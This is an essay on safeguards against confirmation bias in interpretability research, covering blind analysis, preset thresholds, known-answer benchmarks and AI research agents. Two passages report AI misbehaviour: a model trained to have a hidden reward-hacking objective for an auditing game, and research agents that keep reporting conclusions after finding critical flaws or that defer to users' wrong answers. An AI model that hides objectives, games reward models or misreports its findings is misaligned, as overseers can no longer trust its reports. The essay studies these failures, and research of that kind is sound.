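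Comparisons between language models and human brains have similar problems. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined brain recordings of people processing language. Earlier studies had divided the data at random into training and test sets, so scans taken moments apart could be split between them. Because neighbouring scans resemble each other, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues kept neighbouring scans together, sentence length and position explained the success of untrained models in their main dataset. Those two features and fixed word vectors explained most of the success of trained models, and context explained a small remainder. Hadidi and colleagues (2025) also traced part of the reported match between models and brains to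 simple confounds and choices of evaluation method.

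## Which safeguards keep an analysis from returning its own assumptions?

Other researchers found the flaw in the grid-cell studies by retraining the networks with different targets. Scientists have procedures that depend less on such persistence. Each guards against a particular error and has a drawback. Most come from other sciences, and researchers have rarely measured how well they work in interpretability.

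### Claims that an experiment can refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that some possible result would contradict. They wanted researchers to state what they expect if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. The claim "this neuron is involved in recognising dogs" is compatible with almost any result. A more testable claim is that removing the neuron will lower accuracy on dogs by at least five points and on other animals by less than one, because an experiment could contradict either prediction.

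The bell curve is a standard example of misleading intuition. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre, and people expect the same in any number of dimensions. But a random point from a standard bell curve in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's activations, almost always lies about 28 units (√768) from the centre. The points form a thin shell around nearly empty space. This can spoil a common way of visualising neurons, in which a program constructs a neuron's ideal input. If the neuron responds to images of random static, the program may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

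If a saliency map explains a network's decision, people who see it should be better at predicting what the network will do. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments that tested this. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers to questions about images, and in the other they helped only a little.

Stating a claim this way takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim will hold up. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that causal methods produce more testable hypotheses than the older visualisations did. They also find that many proposed features fail as explanations. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours at once, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs.

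### Thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who sets a numerical threshold before the analysis cannot quietly lower it afterwards. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four such thresholds for a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that processed strings of nested brackets. The aim was to describe the network completely and check that the description matched it.

| What the description had to match | Threshold | Result for the main network |
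|---|---|---|
| The network's output probabilities | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Failed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| The network's weights | Largest average squared error below 0.001 | Passed by construction |
| The effect of patching each component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by construction |
| The effect of removing each component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by construction |

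The last three results are uninformative because McCann changed other parts of the plan. McCann had planned to compile the description from a hand-written program, but instead built it from the trained network's own weights, so it was bound to match them. The original method of predicting a component's effect gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges this and counts only the first threshold as a real test of the main network. Fixing a threshold in advance therefore helps only if the researcher also fixes what will be measured.

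The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the description to copies of the network trained from other random starting points. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, a clear failure, and McCann proposed that the copies compute the same thing in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always predicting the average. After a single rotation, it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. The same held for nine copies of a larger language model, Pythia-70m, which McCann had not used to come up with the idea.

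### Rival hypotheses and new data

A result can pass a strict threshold and still fit several explanations. Researchers can distinguish between them by working out what each explanation predicts and measuring something on which the predictions differ. Zhong and colleagues did this when they compared the clock and pizza formulas on the same addition networks.

Lee and colleagues describe a case where more data of the same kind would not help. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose one neuron controls the choice of the masculine "el", and in the training text all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "man". Sentences like those in the training text fit both readings, so telling them apart requires sentences about female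 doctors or men in other jobs.

Testing an explanation on a fresh sample of similar inputs can expose patterns that arose by chance, while testing it on a different kind of input can show that it was too broad or about the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that Kissane and colleagues had found in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

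The main difficulty is thinking of the rival explanation, and the person who does is often not the author. Silberzahn and Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as König (king) were more likely to become managers. When a sceptical colleague, Uri Simonsohn, asked for the data, they reran their analysis and got the same result. Simonsohn used a better method and found no connection. The three published the correction together.

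### Blind analysis

In 2015, the psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter called in *Nature* for wider use of blind analysis, which was already routine in parts of particle physics and cosmology. MacCoun explained the method in an interview with Stanford News (2015). A computer hides the true results by adding random noise or a fixed error, or by scrambling the labels. The researchers choose their methods and exclusions without knowing which choices favour their hypothesis, and only then see the real results. They may continue the analysis afterwards, but must label anything new "post-blind" so readers know to trust it less.

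Blind analysis addresses the error that Feynman described in measurements of the electron's charge. If a computer had added a secret number to every physicist's result, the physicists could not have known whether their values were close to Millikan's, so they would have had no reason to search harder for mistakes in some results than in others.

Blinding usually takes two people. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, one person manages and disguises the data and another designs the analysis. *Flexible Yet Fair* presents this method as an alternative to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see any data. An analyst working blind can still adapt to surprises such as missing values. Blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, according to Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts*. Cosmologists who combine several kinds of measurement also have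 to hide the answer while still being able to check whether the measurements agree.

The argument for blinding is stronger than the direct evidence that it improves results, and MacCoun wanted scientists to test blinding like any other treatment. Blinding also can't correct a bias that enters before the analysis. For example, blinded researchers would have found hexagonal grids just as easily in networks with centre-surround targets.

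### Many teams, one dataset

Silberzahn and Uhlmann's experience with Simonsohn led them to have 29 teams analyse the same data on red cards in football. Each team described its approach, and the organisers circulated the descriptions without the findings so that the teams could judge one another's methods without knowing the results. The teams then revised their own methods. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely as light-skinned players to receive a red card. Most team leaders eventually accepted that there was a correlation, but the group's conclusion was probably more tentative than a single team's paper would have been.

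Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did something similar in neuroscience. They gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, which describes the dataset, gives the aim as measuring how much results vary between teams. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. Figures in *The Failure of Blobology* show that 84% answered yes to one question, while on five others the share was between about a fifth and just over a third. When 37% of teams answer yes, two teams picked at random disagree with probability

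2 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.47

*The Failure of Blobology* argues that yes-or-no answers create some of this disagreement. With a cut-off of 3.1, a team that calculates a score of 3.2 reports activity and a team that calculates 3.0 does not, although their results are nearly the same. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also found that many teams' brain maps were similar before the final cut-off was applied, and that pooling the maps produced a consensus. Interpretability researchers who ask several teams whether a circuit "exists" would face the same problem, so they should compare the effects the teams measured.

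Silberzahn and Uhlmann acknowledge that the method takes enormous resources to answer a single question. It also doesn't test assumptions that all the teams share. All 29 teams used the same ratings of skin colour, and none considered whether a player was darker or lighter than his teammates. If 29 teams had probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs, they might well have agreed on the wrong labels.

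### Tests with known answers

Researchers can directly measure how often an interpretability method goes wrong by testing it on a network whose workings they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks from short programs, such as one that counts how often each symbol occurs. The programmer writes in a language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer, and Tracr calculates weights that carry out the program. Because the weights are compiled rather than trained, the programmer knows what every component does and can count it as an error when a method assigns a component some other function.

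Networks compiled from hand-written programs may be too tidy to be a realistic test. McCann's program for the bracket task needed 3 attention heads and 15 neurons. The trained network used all 8 of its heads to varying degrees and all 256 neurons in each layer, so a method that works on the compiled network could still fail on the trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to close this gap with InterpBench (2024). They train networks in the usual way but also train them to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they swap an activation between two inputs and adjust the weights until the output changes as it would under the algorithm. They also train the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, and the circuit is still known. However, ordinary training does not force a network to follow one clean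 algorithm. A good score on InterpBench shows that a method can find such an algorithm when there is one, but doesn't show how the method behaves on networks without one.

An auditing game tests people as well as methods. For one such game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

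Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause without knowing how the model had been trained. Three discovered the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is good evidence that researchers can find something they were not told to expect, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. All four teams also examined the same model and knew they were looking for a problem. Testing teams on a second model without a hidden objective would have shown how often they report one that isn't there.

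### Evidence from training history

Naomi Saphra argued in the essay "Interpretability Creationism" (2023) that explaining a finished network without considering its training is like explaining an animal without considering evolution. A structure may look purposeful even if it is left over from an earlier stage of training or is a side effect of something else. Researchers can check for this by saving copies of the network during training and seeing whether the structure appears before the ability it supposedly explains. They can also interfere with the structure while the network is learning.

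In 2023, Chen, Saphra and colleagues studied attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads developed abruptly during a short period of training, and grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this development throughout training, the model did not acquire normal grammatical ability. This supports the view that BERT's syntactic structure matters, without relying on a probe. But briefly suppressing the heads produced a better model overall, so the familiar structure also seems to have kept the model from learning something useful.

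The cost is considerable. Many companies do not release intermediate copies of their models, and retraining a large one is beyond most research groups.

### What to report, and when to decide it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they would accept, and how they judge the fit. They should then report how poorly the best explanation fits, how much the result varies, and which alternatives remain. If several circuits fit equally well, they should present all of them. For Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, the only acceptable explanations were linear maps onto trees defined by one annotation scheme. Stating this makes it clear that the method assumes a tree shape.

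These rules don't stop a researcher from admitting only explanations that favour a preferred theory, but they let readers see that it happened. They also take little computation. To estimate uncertainty, for example, a researcher can draw 1,000 random samples from the same sentences, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score for each from saved activations. The spread of those scores reflects only the uncertainty due to the choice of sentences, and can't show that a probe's accuracy was the right thing to measure.

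Researchers need to make these choices before they see the results, because later inspection may not reveal how they were made. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example in which a bank has refused a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two explanations are available:

- She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000.
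- She would have got it if she had been 31, with a permanent job and €26,000.

If the bank has to choose the explanation that changes the fewest facts, it must give the first, which reveals that gender mattered. If it has to choose the one with the smallest distance after rescaling the facts, it must give the second, whose distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are defensible, but a bank that picks the second rule after seeing the explanations hides the role of gender, and an auditor who reruns its code will find nothing wrong.

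Small audits make detection harder still. In one experiment with real data, the provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex or marital status. Only 8 of the first 100 explanations broke the rule it had announced, and none of those were among the first ten. If 8% of cases break the rule, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss them all with probability 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. The auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The study therefore favours fixed, standard procedures over attempts to detect selection afterwards. It examined a simpler kind of model than a neural network, but a researcher who picks a probing metric after seeing the scores has the same freedom to select.

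### Do AI agents analyse more fairly?

AI agents, language models that plan and run experiments by themselves, can carry out far more checks than a person. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of circuits from six earlier studies. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But the model could reproduce the circuit for the "Mary and John" task from memory, without running any experiment, and it gave no sign of recognising the task during the analysis. An agent's agreement with a published finding is therefore not an independent replication if its model was trained on the paper.

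To find out whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Performance hardly changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply, so the agent did depend on the evidence. Its steady performance at lower values might mean either that it relied on memory or that it could still make out the evidence despite the noise.

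The agent's experiments also cast doubt on researchers' description of one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The experiments did not consistently show this behavior, and in a follow-up on 150 passages, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Agents seem to be better at proposing explanations than at testing them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents built on stronger models usually produced well-grounded hypotheses but often failed at the causal tests because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run.

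A user's expectations can also sway agents. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of nine models and had no detectable effect on the other three, all versions of Claude. Some models retrieved less of the evidence against the suggestion, and others opened that evidence but still answered wrongly.

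When told to search for contrary evidence, one model became 23 points more accurate, while another opened more of that evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. Hypotheses that the agents formed themselves did less harm than those supplied by the user, so the cause may be deference to the user as much as confirmation bias. Either way, the result would be the same for a researcher who gives an agent a favourite theory to check.

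Reasoning longer does not necessarily make an agent test its ideas more severely. When Jhaveri and colleagues let the model Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering in their version of Wason's game, it discovered the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%. But for every triple it proposed that agreed with its guess, it proposed only 0.14 that conflicted, down from 0.50. Telling it to construct triples opposite to its last one in some respect raised its success rate to 61%.

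Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 complete research projects by AI agents in several sciences. In 60.8% of them, the agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed. In 82.5%, it identified a critical flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. These assessments came from an AI judge that agreed well with human experts overall, though Fei and colleagues place less confidence in the category that includes the 82.5% figure. To keep agents from reporting conclusions they have found to be flawed, they suggest that the surrounding software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This safeguard would not depend on the agent's good judgement.

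Agents make thorough testing easier, but they don't make it impartial. A researcher can reduce the risk of bias by not telling the agent the expected answer and by keeping a record of its failed experiments.

### Room for exploration

Researchers can reasonably object that nobody discovers anything by following such rules. They choose where to look based on what they expect to find. Nanda recoded the Othello discs on a hunch, and the study of card shuffles began with a mathematical idea at a party. If reviewers demanded thresholds and blinding for every plot, they would discourage the work that produces hypotheses.

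Supporters of strict testing largely agree that intuition and exploration have a place in research. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential and want researchers to start from it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules. MacCoun reported that blind analysis had made Perlmutter's group more creative.

The difficulty comes when a paper presents the product of a search as the result of a test. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If a head with no special role has a 1% chance of looking like a "pronoun head", and the heads are independent, the chance that at least one will look like it is

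1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 76%

Finding such a head justifies studying it but provides almost no evidence that the label is right. If the researcher then tests only that head on new sentences, the chance of a false success returns to 1%. Researchers can explore freely as long as they report which results came from the search and which from the test.

### A protocol for "layer 10 resolves pronouns"

Coreference had an expected layer of 9.47 in the 24-layer BERT, which might lead a researcher to claim that layer 10 resolves pronouns. The researcher could make this claim testable by writing: "In English sentences with two possible referents, layer 10 adds to the pronoun's activation the information about which person it means, and BERT uses that information to answer." A suitable input is "Anna lent Julia money because she was rich. Here 'she' means", followed by a hidden word that BERT should fill in as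 "Anna". If BERT does little better than guessing on such sentences, it lacks the ability that the claim is meant to explain, and the study ends.

Next, the researcher lists rival explanations. Layer 10 might record the person's name or her role as lender or borrower, and either would count as resolving the pronoun. Or it might only copy "rich" or "broke" to the pronoun, and later layers would then resolve it. The researcher can take the activation of "she" after layer 10 from another sentence, patch it into the first one, and see which name BERT outputs.

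| Source of the patched activation | Prediction if it carries the name | If it carries the role | If it carries only the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna lent Julia money because she was broke | Julia | Julia | Julia |
| Julia lent Anna money because she was rich | Julia | Anna | Anna |
| Anna lent Julia money although she was broke | Anna | Anna | Julia |

All three explanations predict "Julia" for the first sentence, the obvious one to try, so it can't distinguish between them. It is still needed to check that the patch has an effect, since a patch with no effect would also leave the answer at "Anna". The results are consistent with the claim if the first sentence changes the answer and the third does not.

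The claim is also specific to layer 10. If it is right, patching after layer 9 should have little effect, because layer 10 would recompute the referent from the rest of the sentence. For the first source sentence, the researcher might require the share of changed answers to rise by at least 40 points from layer 9 to layer 10 and by no more than 10 points at any other layer. The third source sentence should change fewer than 10% of answers. A rise from 8% to 61% would meet the 40-point requirement. A rise from 30% to 37%, with similar steps before and after, would refute the claim and suggest gradual processing.

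The researcher can use 100 sets of sentences to debug the code and settle the details of the analysis. A colleague who does not know the claim writes another 400 sets with different verbs and names, runs them through the model, and replaces the layer numbers in the results with random letters. The researcher then decides which sentences to exclude without knowing whether the exclusions favor the result for layer 10.

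Researchers should also run the same code on two small networks with known answers, one built to resolve pronouns in a single layer and the other across several. If the code reports a single layer for both, the method produces that answer regardless of how the network works. Random changes of the same size as the patches show how easily BERT's answer changes for unrelated reasons. A researcher who adds a probe also needs a control task.

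The main experiment takes 400 × 3 × 24 = 28,800 patched runs, a small job for one graphics processor. With 400 sets, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the claim passes, the paper should restrict it to this copy of BERT and these kinds of sentences, and state whether the tests separated names from roles. The researcher can then give the model to a second team and, without mentioning layer 10, ask where, if anywhere, the model links pronouns to what they refer to. If that team answers "gradually, between layers 7 and 14", the paper should report both answers.
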